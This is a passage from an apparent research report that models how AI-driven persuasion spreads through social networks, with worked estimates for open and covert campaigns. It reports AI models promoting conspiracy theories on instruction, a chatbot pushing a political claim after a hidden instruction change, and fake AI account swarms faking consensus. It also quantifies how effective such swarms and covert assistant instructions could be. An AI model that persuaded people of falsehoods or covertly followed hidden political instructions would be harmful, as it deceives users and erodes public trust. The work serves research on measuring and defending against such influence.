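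The group's average answer also changed, although the plain model predicts no change when everyone has four neighbours and is equally open to them. The average's error fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, and it fell in 12 of the 13 networks. In control groups, whose members revised without seeing anyone else's answer, the error hardly changed. The networks improved because people who were further from the truth revised more, even when they were no further from their neighbours, which gave accurate people more influence. The same may not be true of opinions that come from an AI, because these participants had worked out their first answers themselves. If it is true, a campaign for a false claim would lose part of its effect once people talked it over.

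The results from the star networks fit the model's account of influence. When the central person's first answer was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, the group's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32 standard deviations. When it was on the opposite side, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01.

In all of these networks, the software calculated the neighbours' average and showed participants only that number. The experiment therefore shows that most people move towards an average when given one, but not that they would work one out from a dozen separate conversations.

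### Majorities and medians

People often learn what others chose, such as which candidate they support, but not how sure they are. Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri studied this case in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (2020), with 665 people in Indian villages and 350 university students in Mexico City. Each participant joined an anonymous network of seven, received a private clue about which of two bags the researchers had picked, and guessed which it was. In each later round, participants saw their neighbours' latest guesses and guessed again. With only two possible answers, the equivalent of DeGroot's rule is to follow the majority.

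The alternative is a fully rational learner, who works out how much independent information lies behind each guess. The two differ most clearly in what Chandrasekhar and colleagues call a clan, a group whose members each have more links inside it than outside. Once majority-followers in a clan agree, they never change their minds, even if wrong. In cases where rational learners would have abandoned a wrong guess, the villagers' clans stuck to it 95% of the time and the students' clans 30%. The rule therefore describes some groups of people better than others. Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimate that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were rational learners and the rest followed the majority, with standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points.

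The majority value in a list of zeros and ones is its median, and there is evidence that people also follow something like a median when the answers are ordinary numbers. *Rethinking the Micro-Foundation of Opinion Dynamics* (2019) uses data from online experiments in which groups of six anonymous people answered 30 questions and revised their answers after seeing the others'. A weighted median predicted the revisions with significantly smaller errors than a weighted average.

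A temporary influencer's effect depends heavily on whether people adopt the median or the average of the opinions around them. Suppose five people start at 0, and each gives equal weight to all five opinions, including their own. An influencer moves some of them to 1 and then leaves. The table shows where the group settles (own calculation).

| People persuaded | Group follows the average | Group follows the median |
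|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 |

Under the median rule, one round of conversation brings everyone in a group to the opinion most of them held, so a campaign's effect depends on how its contacts are distributed among groups. In a population of 100 separate groups of five, if the influencer persuades two people in every group, the average opinion ends at 0.4 under averaging and at 0 under the median rule. If it persuades three people in each of 66 groups, using two fewer contacts, the average ends at 0.396 under averaging and at 0.66 under the median rule (own calculation). An AI system whose users are scattered thinly among non-users would resemble the first case, and its effect could disappear soon after the campaign stopped.

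Conversation could also add to the effect of persuasion through the double counting that Golub and Jackson describe, which could make one persuaded person's view look like several independent opinions. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) asked people to guess in turn after seeing some of the earlier guesses. They would have been right 69% of the time by following only their own clue. Seeing others' guesses raised this by 8.7 percentage points in sparse networks but only 4.1 in dense ones. The paper finds this consistent with naive updating and not with rational updating.

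People also exchange arguments, which the model leaves out. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, describes an experiment by Mäs and Flache in which the exchange of arguments could explain polarisation without anyone being repelled by an opposing view. Two people who both hold an opinion of 0.7 stay there if they average, but if each tells the other a new supporting argument, both may move to 0.8. A conversation with an AI can supply dozens of such arguments, so persuaded people might have arguments to pass on as well as an opinion.

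Evidence from social media is harder to interpret. *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (2025) notes that the strength of the early opinion models was that they were easy to analyse rather than that they matched data. *Cascade-driven opinion dynamics on social networks* (2025) notes that support for the Friedkin–Johnsen model comes from groups that deliberated offline, whereas people online encounter their contacts' opinions through posts, comments and shares.

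*Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (Berjawi, Khatoun and colleagues, 2026) simulated two Twitter networks, one about COVID-19 and one about the 2020 US election, with a language model playing each user. On a scale from −1 to 1, the language model's predictions of users' opinions were off by 0.15 and 0.12 on average, less than half the error of the best classical model. The users' individual traits contributed most to its accuracy. But the paper measured opinions by the sentiment of tweets, so it predicted what people would post, which may differ from what they believed.

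### From contacted to uncontacted people

Even if people average their friends' opinions, they may not hear about one that a friend has just acquired. Two field experiments on voter turnout measured whether a message spreads beyond the people who receive it. For *Is Voting Contagious?* (2008), David Nickerson sent canvassers to homes with two registered voters. Whoever answered the door heard either an appeal to vote or, for comparison, an appeal to recycle. The appeal to vote raised turnout among the people who answered, and raised it about 60% as much among their housemates.

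This ratio alone doesn't show whether conversation increased the total effect or only divided it between the two people. If turnout behaved like an opinion in the DeGroot model and both people had equal influence, the person who answered the door would have kept 62.5% of the initial change and passed 37.5% to the housemate (own calculation).

The second experiment took place on Facebook on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. About 60 million users saw a message that encouraged them to vote and showed pictures of friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. Bond, Fowler and colleagues estimated in *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (2012) that the message brought about 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through their friends. Nearly all the spread was between close friends, who were likely to know each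 other in person. If opinions spread the same way, most of a person's links on a social network should have a weight near zero in T.

Both experiments show that a brief contact can change the behaviour of people who never received it. However, few people disapprove of voting, so nobody risks much by telling a friend to vote, and the friend doesn't have to give up an opinion to do it. It is more awkward to tell a friend that you have just changed your mind about immigration. None of the AI experiments described so far surveyed the participants' friends or housemates, but one recent set of studies measured an earlier step, whether people would voice their new belief.

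### Beliefs that people don't post

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Only people who rated its truth between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100 could take part. The study then randomly assigned each person a language model that argued for or against the theory. It had no control group because similar earlier experiments had found almost no change among people who talked to an AI about something else.

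In the first study, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. Participants started at about 55, so these shifts correspond to a λ of roughly 0.30 and 0.22 (own calculation). In the second study, the ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9.

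The averages do not show how differently the shifts were distributed. In the first study, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Promotion made many people slightly more inclined to believe the theory, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon it almost entirely.

In the third study, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but promotion now raised it by only 4.6. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and often argued against it. Even when it promoted the theory, it was less persuasive than before, though it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context.

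Only the fourth study, with 1,272 people and four newer models, bears on the network. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they were to share it publicly. Five language models, without access to what each person had been told, scored each post for or against the theory. Costello and colleagues counted a post as shared if the writer rated the likelihood above 50 out of 100.

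After debunking, the share of people who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. The next table shows the results for models instructed to promote the theory.

| Model | Change in belief, in points | Change in the share who would post in favour, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | +8.5 |
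| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | −20.8 |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theory and argued against it, so its figures are another case of debunking. The other three models raised belief about as much as they lowered it when debunking, but none of their effects on favourable posts is clearly distinguishable from zero. The estimates for Claude and Grok come close to being distinguishable, so promotion may have had a modest effect on posts. Costello and colleagues found that, in conversations where the model followed its instructions, debunking changed public posting about three times as much as promotion did.

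The difference in posting was just as large among people whose belief hadn't moved towards the AI's position, so it doesn't come from a difference in belief. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately consider plausible, because most don't want to spread falsehoods and people who spread them can lose their reputation.

Nobody read the hypothetical posts, so the study can't show whether they would have persuaded anyone. A public post is also riskier than a remark to a spouse. Conspiracy theories carry a stigma that most policy opinions don't, so people whom an AI has persuaded to support a higher minimum wage may discuss that view freely.

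### What this means for the weights

In the matrix T, the weight t_ij combines how often person i hears from person j with how seriously i takes what j says. Each pair of people has a single weight, which applies whatever opinion j holds. The findings about posts suggest that the weight may depend on how j came to that opinion and which side it supports. The model can't represent this, because the same T would need one weight for j if an AI had talked them out of a belief and a smaller one if it had talked them into it.

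The chain of three people shows how much the difference could matter. Everyone starts at 0, and an influencer contacts person 1 once, with λ = 0.4. The table shows what happens if person 2 then changes the weight they put on person 1 and adjusts the weight on their own opinion by the opposite amount (own calculation).

| Weight on person 1 after the contact | Social influence of person 1 | Opinion on which the group settles |
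|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A third of the usual weight | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| The usual weight | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Twice the usual weight | 0.40 | 0.16 |

In the first row, person 1 keeps quiet about the new opinion but still listens to person 2, and drifts back to 0. The influencer persuades person 1 but has no lasting effect, even with no anchor or forgetting in the model. Conversation keeps the average opinion, weighted by social influence, constant only if people voice their new opinions as readily as their old ones. In the last row, person 1 promotes the new opinion enthusiastically, perhaps because the AI has supplied good arguments, and the effect is larger than the standard formula predicts.

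A campaign's coverage S should therefore count the influence people have when they talk about their new opinion, which could be smaller or larger than their ordinary influence. Measuring λ in a survey gives no information about this difference.

### Networks of language models

Simulated networks of language models are an attractive substitute for networks of people because researchers can observe every message. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulations on five networks of 18 to 42 members, copied from Twitter. In half of the simulations, a single model in the most-followed position argued for a policy throughout ten rounds. In the other half, a second model argued against it. After every round, the researchers measured the other agents' opinions from the probabilities those agents assigned to seven possible answers.

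In the simulations with two opposing persuaders, an agent that saw a persuader's message tended to change its opinion in the next round. Messages passed on by other agents were also measurably associated with such changes, but less strongly. Agents that spread a persuader's position had usually moved towards it first, so the simulations contain the kind of second-hand persuasion that the network model needs. But the agents rarely stated the changes of opinion that the measurements detected, so a study of posts alone would have missed much of the change, as it would have in the experiments on conspiracy theories.

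The averaging rule fits these networks only in part. Probine and colleagues cite one study in which interacting language models failed to reach the consensus that the DeGroot model predicts, and others in which averaging, with or without anchors, described small groups well. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Social Networks of LLM Agents* that a language model's limited attention makes it concentrate on a few prominent sources among those it can see. It then takes into account fewer opinions than its links in the network suggest, and a few agents can dominate a population of any size.

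Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, put people and language models into the same network. The network was a grid of 25 positions, each holding a statement about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at each position read the neighbouring statements, chose one and rewrote it. The variance of the final statements, scored as −1, 0 or 1, was 0.45 with people only, 0.36 on average with models only, and 0.20 with an equal mix.

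These figures are weak evidence that AI brings people together, because Gaubert and colleagues ran the human and mixed networks only once each. They also asked participants to choose what the group would most likely agree with, not what they believed. This wording affects the variance, which was 0.57 in networks made up only of models when the researchers asked for the model's own opinion.

These simulations don't establish how people behave. Simulated agents post because researchers prompt them to, and they don't lose friends over what they say. Their opinions also return to defaults from training. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible and help researchers decide what to measure, but only experiments with people can measure how much weight a person gives to a friend's newly acquired opinion.

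### How to measure spillover

The usual persuasion experiment can't detect spillover, because its participants are strangers to one another and the friends they might influence are in neither the AI group nor the control group. If participants know one another, the experiment can also miss the AI's effect on the people it spoke to. Suppose an AI moves half the staff of an office by 10 points, everyone has equal influence, and they all talk until they agree. Both halves end up 5 points higher, so comparing them shows no effect (own calculation).

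Researchers can avoid this by randomising whole groups, such as villages, workplaces or clusters of friends. In some groups the AI talks to a few members, and in the others it talks to nobody or discusses a neutral topic. The effect on uncontacted people is the difference between their opinions and those of similar people in the comparison groups. The groups should have few ties to one another, because any influence that spreads to the comparison groups makes the spillover look smaller than it is.

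Such an experiment has to be large. If the AI moves five people in a group of 20 by 10 points each, everyone has equal influence, and the group reaches agreement, all 20 end up 2.5 points higher than they would have without the AI. With a standard deviation of 25 points, and 5% of the variation in opinion lying between groups, researchers would need about 180 groups in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the change in the 15 uncontacted people (own calculation). Surveying everyone beforehand would reduce that number.

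Varying the share of contacted people from group to group would also show which rule people follow. If they average opinions, the final opinion should rise steadily with the share. If they adopt the median, it should barely change until the AI has persuaded about half of the group and then jump.

A cheaper first experiment would use pairs of housemates, as Nickerson's did. One randomly chosen member of each pair would talk to an AI, either about a policy or about something unrelated, and the researchers would survey both members a few weeks later. If the AI moved the first person by 10 points and 37.5% of that passed to the other, the second person would move by 3.75 points. Detecting this would take about 700 pairs in each group (own calculation), which is fewer people than several existing AI experiments recruited. The same survey would help show whether effects that shrink after a month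 have faded or spread.

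## Influencers that never leave, and rivals

Spillover between friends matters less if the influencer can keep reaching everyone directly. The results for a temporary campaign assume that the campaign ends and that nobody argues for the other side, but many uses of AI don't fit these assumptions. An AI system that texts voters for a candidate has little reason to continue after election day. A popular assistant, however, is available all year, although each conversation is short. AI-run accounts can also join a social network as if they were people and stay until someone removes them.

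### Campaigns that end

In the 2026 US midterms, a growing number of candidates used AI agents to text with voters. The agents can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Such a campaign ends with the election, so it closely matches the temporary influencer of Zhuang and colleagues. The data outlast the election, however, and campaigns use the data the agents collect about each voter to shape later messages, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). This could raise λ in the next campaign, though probably not by much, since personalisation added less than half a point on average in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

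Covert campaigns may end only when someone discovers them. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian, whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The Russian operators ran a fake research organization in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and its local employees apparently didn't know whom they worked for. The Iranian operators used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles about the conflict between the US and Iran. These articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026 (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*), so the Iranian campaign had been publishing for about 15 months.

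OpenAI rates the impact of such operations from 1 to 6, and few had scored above 2. It gave the Russian operation a 5 and the Iranian one a 4, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). One Russian fake was an audio clip claiming that Bolivia's government was about to shut off the water in La Paz, which the government publicly denied. Campaigns that placed stories in established media seem to have reached more people than those using fake social media accounts, NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports. This fits the advice on seeding, since one of the outlets that printed the Iranian articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

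The ban closed the operators' accounts but may not have ended the period of outside influence. The Russian operators had already used VPNs to get around OpenAI's block on users in Russia, and the center's employees had produced much of its material without AI. Articles still online can also persuade new readers after the operators have stopped.

### An assistant that stays

An assistant can remain in place while a particular push through it lasts only hours, as happened with Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that the country's government calls unfounded, in replies to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one reply in which Grok answered a question about a baseball player's statistics and then discussed attacks on white farmers.

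Grok's developer, xAI, said an employee had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorization (Newsday, 2025). The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions and have a team monitor its answers around the clock, according to *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (Kachwala, 2025).

The push was easy to notice because Grok posted publicly and raised the subject where it didn't belong. A more restrained instruction in private conversations, like the one in the experiment on universal basic income, could stay in place much longer. Publishing the instructions makes such a push harder to hide, but it wouldn't reveal a bias from the model's training.

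### Accounts that pose as people

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns of AI agents that coordinate, infiltrate communities and fake agreement. In the DeGroot model, such a swarm is a group of stubborn agents inside the network. Its members may appear to listen to people, but they keep pursuing the operator's aim.

An operator can raise the intensity of its influence by adding accounts. Suppose someone gives equal weight to 100 opinions, including their own. If they start following one AI account and weigh it equally, its weight is 1/101, or about 0.01. With ten AI accounts, their combined weight is about 0.09, and with 100 it is 0.5 (own calculation). No single account needs to be persuasive, as long as people believe the accounts belong to separate people.

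Fabricated agreement is especially effective if people follow the median instead of the average. Suppose that five people at 0 all listen to one another equally, and six accounts at 1 join them. After one round, the five people are at 0.55 if they average and at 1 if they adopt the median. With only four accounts, they would be at 0.44 if they average and at 0 if they adopt the median (own calculation). If the platform removes the accounts after that round, the five people stay where they are, because they now agree with one another and have no anchors to pull them back.

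### What staying adds

In the plain DeGroot model, a permanent influencer eventually brings everyone to its opinion. Anchors prevent this. Suppose that the influencer contacts everybody in every round, that it is at 1 and that all anchors are at 0. If people are at x after one contact, the anchors pull them back to θx by the next, which then closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap:

new x = θx + λ(1 − θx) = λ + (1 − λ)θx.

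Opinion stops rising when the new x equals the old one, at

x = λ ÷ (1 − (1 − λ)θ).

With θ = 0.84, which fits an effect with a half-life of about four weeks, and λ = 0.05 a week, this plateau is 0.25. Just before each contact, opinion is at 0.21. If people have different anchors, their influence-weighted average settles a quarter of the way from the average anchor to the influencer's opinion (own calculation).

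The next table compares campaigns of different lengths. In each one, the influencer contacts everybody once a week with λ = 0.05 (own calculation).

| Length of campaign | No anchors: at the end | No anchors: 10 weeks later | θ = 0.84: at the end | θ = 0.84: 10 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 10 weeks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 52 weeks | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
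| No end | approaches 1 | – | 0.25 | – |

Without anchors, an influencer that stays for a year instead of ten weeks more than doubles its effect, and the effect remains after it leaves. With anchors, the extra 42 weeks keep opinion at its peak for longer but add almost nothing to the peak.

The plateau also makes it easier to estimate a permanent assistant's effect from a short experiment. If each contact is weak and its effect halves every four weeks, a steady influencer reaches three quarters of its plateau after eight weeks. The covert assistant in the experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, so a permanent version would level off at about 0.045 (own calculation). This figure is rough because contacts became more frequent towards the end and the half-life comes from a different topic.

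People may also respond to a persistent influencer by becoming less open. *Steering Opinion through Dynamic Stackelberg Optimization* (Rastgoftar, 2025) models a game in which stubborn agents move first and ordinary people then choose their openness in each round. The ordinary people prefer low openness but also want the population's average opinion to be close to a target. In the formula for the plateau, a fall in θ from 0.84 to 0.5 would lower opinion from 0.25 to 0.10 (own calculation).

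A permanent influencer could still bring people all the way to its opinion if it slowly moved their anchors. If anchors move 1% of the way towards people's current opinions each week, the influencer with λ = 0.05 brings them halfway to its own opinion in five to six years, and eventually all the way (own calculation). An experiment lasting a few months would show the plateau but not this slow rise. Whether anchors follow opinions therefore matters even more for a permanent assistant than for a temporary campaign.

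### Many short windows

An AI assistant is a temporary influencer for someone who talks to it about politics once a month. But the assistant is always talking to someone in the population, so its effect on the network is close to that of an influencer who never leaves.

Suppose everyone has one conversation with the influencer every four weeks, with λ = 0.2 and θ = 0.84, and people don't talk to one another. Each person's opinion eventually swings between 0.33 just after a conversation and 0.17 just before the next. If a quarter of the population has its conversation each week, these swings cancel and the average opinion stays at 0.26. If people do talk to one another, and reach agreement after every round, the average is 0.25. An influencer who contacts everyone every week with λ = 0.05 achieves exactly the same average (own calculation).

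The pauses have to be short compared with the time the effect takes to fade. If the same conversations took place only before elections two years apart, almost nothing would be left of one campaign's effect when the next began. Without anchors, each campaign would add to the effect of the last, however long the pause between them.

An assistant whose operator keeps the same bias for years has a long window of influence, even if each person uses it only briefly. If the operator changes the bias every few months, each version is a temporary influencer, and the next version starts from the opinions people held when the previous one ended.

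### An assistant that learns from its users

So far, the influencer has had a fixed opinion. An assistant without a hidden instruction takes its views partly from what people write, and the people it talks to then write more. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add such an assistant to the DeGroot model. If a(t) is its output after t rounds, the rules are

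a(t+1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ)(α_1 p_1(t) + … + α_n p_n(t))

p_i(t+1) = (1 − β_i)(t_i1 p_1(t) + … + t_in p_n(t)) + β_i a(t).

The training weight α_i is how much person i's opinion counts in the assistant's training data, and these weights sum to 1. The reliance β_i is the weight person i puts on the assistant, much like λ for an influencer who contacts everybody in every round. The assistant keeps a share ρ of its old output in each round, so it updates quickly when ρ is low.

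This assistant isn't a stubborn agent, because its output both responds to people's opinions and influences them. Its first output is a weighted average of their starting opinions, so it adds no opinion of its own to the network. People still reach a consensus that is a weighted average of their starting opinions, and the assistant changes only how much each person's opinion counts.

Acemoglu and colleagues measure success by the learning gap, which is the distance between this consensus and the plain average of everyone's starting opinions. That average is the natural benchmark if everyone begins with an independent and equally good estimate of some fact. The assistant improves learning if it brings the consensus closer to that average.

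To see when this happens, they divide people into a majority and a minority, with both groups talking mostly among themselves. This segregation gives the majority a share of influence larger than its share of the population. In the next table, the majority is twice as large as the minority, and two people are five times as likely to be connected if they are in the same group. Everyone gives the assistant a weight of 0.1, and ρ is 0.5. I calculated the table's values from the paper's formula.

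| Majority's share of the training weight | Majority's share of influence on the final opinion |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.76 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 0.50 | 0.68 |

The fair share is 0.67 because the majority makes up two thirds of the population. An assistant that weights the two groups by size in training corrects part of the distortion, and one that weights them equally nearly removes it. An assistant that draws 90% of its training weight from the majority makes the distortion worse.

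Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general condition for this harm. If the majority is π times as large as the minority and both groups rely equally on the assistant, learning worsens whenever the majority's share of the training weight exceeds π²/(π² + 1). For a majority twice as large, this threshold is 80%. Without an assistant, the majority's share of influence could at most approach the same threshold, as the two groups became completely separate (own calculation). Above the threshold, the training data give the majority more weight than any degree of segregation would, and the learning gap grows as the groups become more segregated.

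Giving the minority more than half of the training weight isn't a safe remedy. When people rely only a little on the assistant, this weighting improves learning at intermediate levels of segregation, but it overcorrects if the groups mix freely. If the groups hardly talk to each other, the minority's errors reach everyone through the assistant with too little correction from the majority.

A developer rarely knows exactly how segregated a society is or who relies on the assistant most, so Acemoglu and colleagues look for training weights that improve learning across a range of cases. In their main result, they prove that a range of training weights does this when ρ is above a threshold, meaning that the assistant updates slowly. Below the threshold, essentially none does, because a fast assistant learns from opinions that it has just helped to shape. In the example with proportional training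 weights, the majority has 0.74 of the influence if ρ = 0.05 and 0.69 if ρ = 0.95 (own calculation).

Several specialised assistants can avoid this problem. In a version of the model with two topics, each group knows about one topic, and a separate assistant learns about each topic only from the group that knows it. If each group also relies more on its own topic's assistant than the other group does, learning improves on both topics, even with fast updating. Replacing the two assistants with a single general one makes learning worse on at least one topic.

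A slow assistant can also weaken a temporary campaign, because its output still reflects what people thought before the campaign. Suppose the people and the assistant all start at 0, and an influencer moves the people to 0.2 and then leaves. Without the assistant, the people would stay at 0.2. With β = 0.1, they settle at 0.17 if ρ = 0.5 and at only 0.07 if ρ = 0.95. In general, a share (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + β) of the effect remains (own calculation).

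A campaign could get around this by influencing the training data as well. In the plain model, if even 1% of the training weight always goes to an outside opinion, everyone eventually adopts that opinion. But with β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, closing half of the gap to that opinion takes about 830 rounds, or 16 years if a round lasts a week (own calculation).

### Rivals who stay

Other influencers usually argue for the opposite side. Li and Tan extend their model to several influencers who send messages in every round. If people give every influencer the same weight, opinion settles at the average of the influencers' aims in any network, even one where some people are far more important than others. Each influencer sends more extreme messages to the important people, but their rivals do the same, and the messages cancel out.

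The number of influencers on each side therefore matters. A government that promotes a vaccine is unlikely to succeed, even if it spends heavily, when all the other influencers strongly oppose it. Influencers with the same aim benefit from one another's work, so each can send milder messages and spend less.

If one influencer carries more weight than the other, the result depends on the network. In a symmetric network, people still agree, on an opinion closer to the stronger influencer's aim. In other networks, they often keep disagreeing for as long as the influencers are active. Li and Tan explain this disagreement with a network in which everyone gives the same high weight to one opinion leader. The stronger influencer has an advantage in persuading the leader, so the weaker one puts more of its effort into the followers. Everyone ends up closer to the stronger influencer's aim than to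 the weaker one's, and the leader ends up closest.

Such disagreement requires influencers who stay, but not stubborn people or a limit on whom people listen to. Suppose that in every round an influencer with opinion 1 contacts person 1 in the chain and a rival with opinion 0 contacts person 3, both with λ = 0.4. The three people's opinions settle at 0.79, 0.50 and 0.21. If both influencers then leave, all three opinions converge to 0.50 (own calculation).

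An election can involve more than two sides, such as two parties and a foreign government. Tumu, Vasile and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Social Influence*, allow any number of permanent influencers, each with a fixed budget of attention to divide among the people in a network. Because the influencers never stop, people's final opinions don't depend on their starting opinions, however small the budgets are.

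If permanent influencers each spread their budget evenly over everyone, opinion settles at the average of the influencers' opinions, weighted by their budgets. Suppose two parties at 0 and 1 each add a weight of 0.2 to every person's existing total of 1, and a foreign government at 1 adds 0.05. Opinion settles at 0.25 ÷ 0.45 = 0.56, compared with 0.50 without the foreign government. If all three had a tenth of these budgets, opinion would settle at the same value, but more slowly, because only the relative sizes of permanent influencers' budgets affect the final opinion. For temporary influencers, the absolute sizes matter too. If all three were active for just one round and people started at 0.50, opinion would be 0.52 with the full budgets and 0.502 with a tenth of them (own calculation).

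The best way to distribute a budget is hard to compute, so Tumu and colleagues developed an approximate method that is more than ten times as fast as a standard solver and gets within 7% of its results. On random networks of 100 people, the method allocated similar amounts of attention to most people and more only to the most central tenth.

### Who speaks last

When rival campaigns follow one another, the later one has an advantage. Suppose each contacts everybody once with intensity λ. The first campaign gains a share λ of everyone's opinion. The second also gains λ, but it multiplies every earlier share by 1 − λ, which leaves the first with λ(1 − λ). If people start at 0.50 and λ = 0.2, a first campaign pushing towards 1 raises their opinion to 0.60, and a second pushing towards 0 lowers it to 0.48, below where it started (own calculation).

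The next table shows each side's share of the final opinion in the plain model, with λ = 0.2 (own calculation).

| Schedule | First campaign | Second campaign | Starting opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contact each | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Ten contacts each, one campaign after the other | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Ten contacts each, in turn | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.01 |

A campaign that stops long before its rival can lose almost everything it gained, even in a model where opinions never fade. Its effect lasts only as long as nobody else makes a comparable effort. A campaign that keeps responding to its rival loses much less.

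Anchors increase the later campaign's advantage. With θ = 0.84 and one contact per side, four weeks apart, the first campaign's share right after the second contact is 0.08 and its rival's is 0.20. Without anchors, the order hardly matters for small campaigns. If each campaign reaches people with 1% of the social influence and opinions converge between the two campaigns, the first campaign's share is 0.001996 and the second's is 0.002 (own calculation).

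In experiments on conspiracy theories, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that a corrective conversation could undo the effect of an earlier one in which an AI had promoted the theory. In their first study, promotion raised belief from about 55 to 69. A correction that argues for 0 would need a λ of 0.20 to bring belief back to 55 (own calculation), slightly less than the λ of 0.22 for the debunking conversations.

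In the plain model, a correction doesn't have to reach the people the campaign persuaded. The consensus returns to its old value if the opinions of any group with the same combined influence shift by the same amount in the opposite direction. But if people keep a promoted belief to themselves, as many of the participants who wrote hypothetical posts did, correcting their friends does little to correct them unless those friends bring the subject up.

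## A worked estimate for an AI campaign

This section works through an estimate for a campaign that uses AI to argue for one side of a policy question, either in open conversations or through a hidden instruction to an assistant. The estimate is an illustration, not a forecast, and any result without a named source is this report's own calculation. Readers who prefer other values can substitute them and repeat the steps.

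### Intensity

In the field experiment on universal basic income (UBI), one open conversation moved people by 0.49 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The estimate assumes a starting distance of 3 points, so

λ = 0.49 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.16.

The baseline data from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla support this assumption. About 33% of participants opposed UBI, 7% were neutral and 60% supported it, with an average rating of about 3.35. The chatbot argued against each person's own view, so it pushed opponents toward 5 and supporters toward 1. Given these figures, the average distance to these endpoints must be between 2.4 and 3.7 points, and it is 3.0 if the opponents' average rating was 2. λ is therefore between 0.13 and 0.21.

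A real campaign argues for the same side with everyone, and λ may depend on the side. The open conversation moved supporters of UBI by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by only 0.22. If both groups started 3 points away, λ is about 0.19 for a campaign against UBI and 0.10 for a campaign in favour of it.

### An open campaign

Suppose the campaign talks to 10% of the people on a network, and they have average social influence, so S = 0.10. One round of conversations then closes Sλ = 0.016, or 1.6%, of the distance between the consensus and the campaign's position. After ten rounds, the formula for a temporary influencer gives

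I = 1 − (1 − 0.10 × 0.163)¹⁰ ≈ 0.15.

With 1% coverage, one round closes 0.16% of the distance and ten rounds close 1.6%.

The ten-round figures assume that people reach agreement between contacts. If they hardly talk to one another during the campaign, ten rounds at 10% coverage could close as little as 8% of the distance.

Reply rates in real text-message campaigns have been closer to 1% than to 10%. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, the group Defend Our Courts used a chatbot to text voters it had identified as undecided, in support of the liberal candidate. More than 1.1 million people received messages and over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). At that reply rate of about 0.9%, texting every voter in a state would give an S of about 0.01. The campaign lasted less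 than three weeks (Deseret News, 2026), enough time for perhaps three weekly conversations.

Another firm, Vector Political, said it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). It also said that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts, which means 0.5–2% of recipients have a long exchange. Only an exchange of that length resembles the conversations that produced λ = 0.16, so 1% may be a generous value for S.

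### A covert campaign

The hidden instruction moved the assistant's users by 0.05 points in eight weeks, or about 1.7% of a 3-point distance, with a confidence interval from almost zero to about 3.4%. This shift is an average over all users, so we multiply it only by the share of the population that uses the assistant. If 10% use it and have average influence, the campaign closes 0.17% of the distance, about as much as having one open conversation each with 1% of the population.

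A covert campaign about an election would probably have fewer openings than one about UBI, because only 0.74% of conversations on the experimental platform were about the 2026 midterms.

### Adding forgetting

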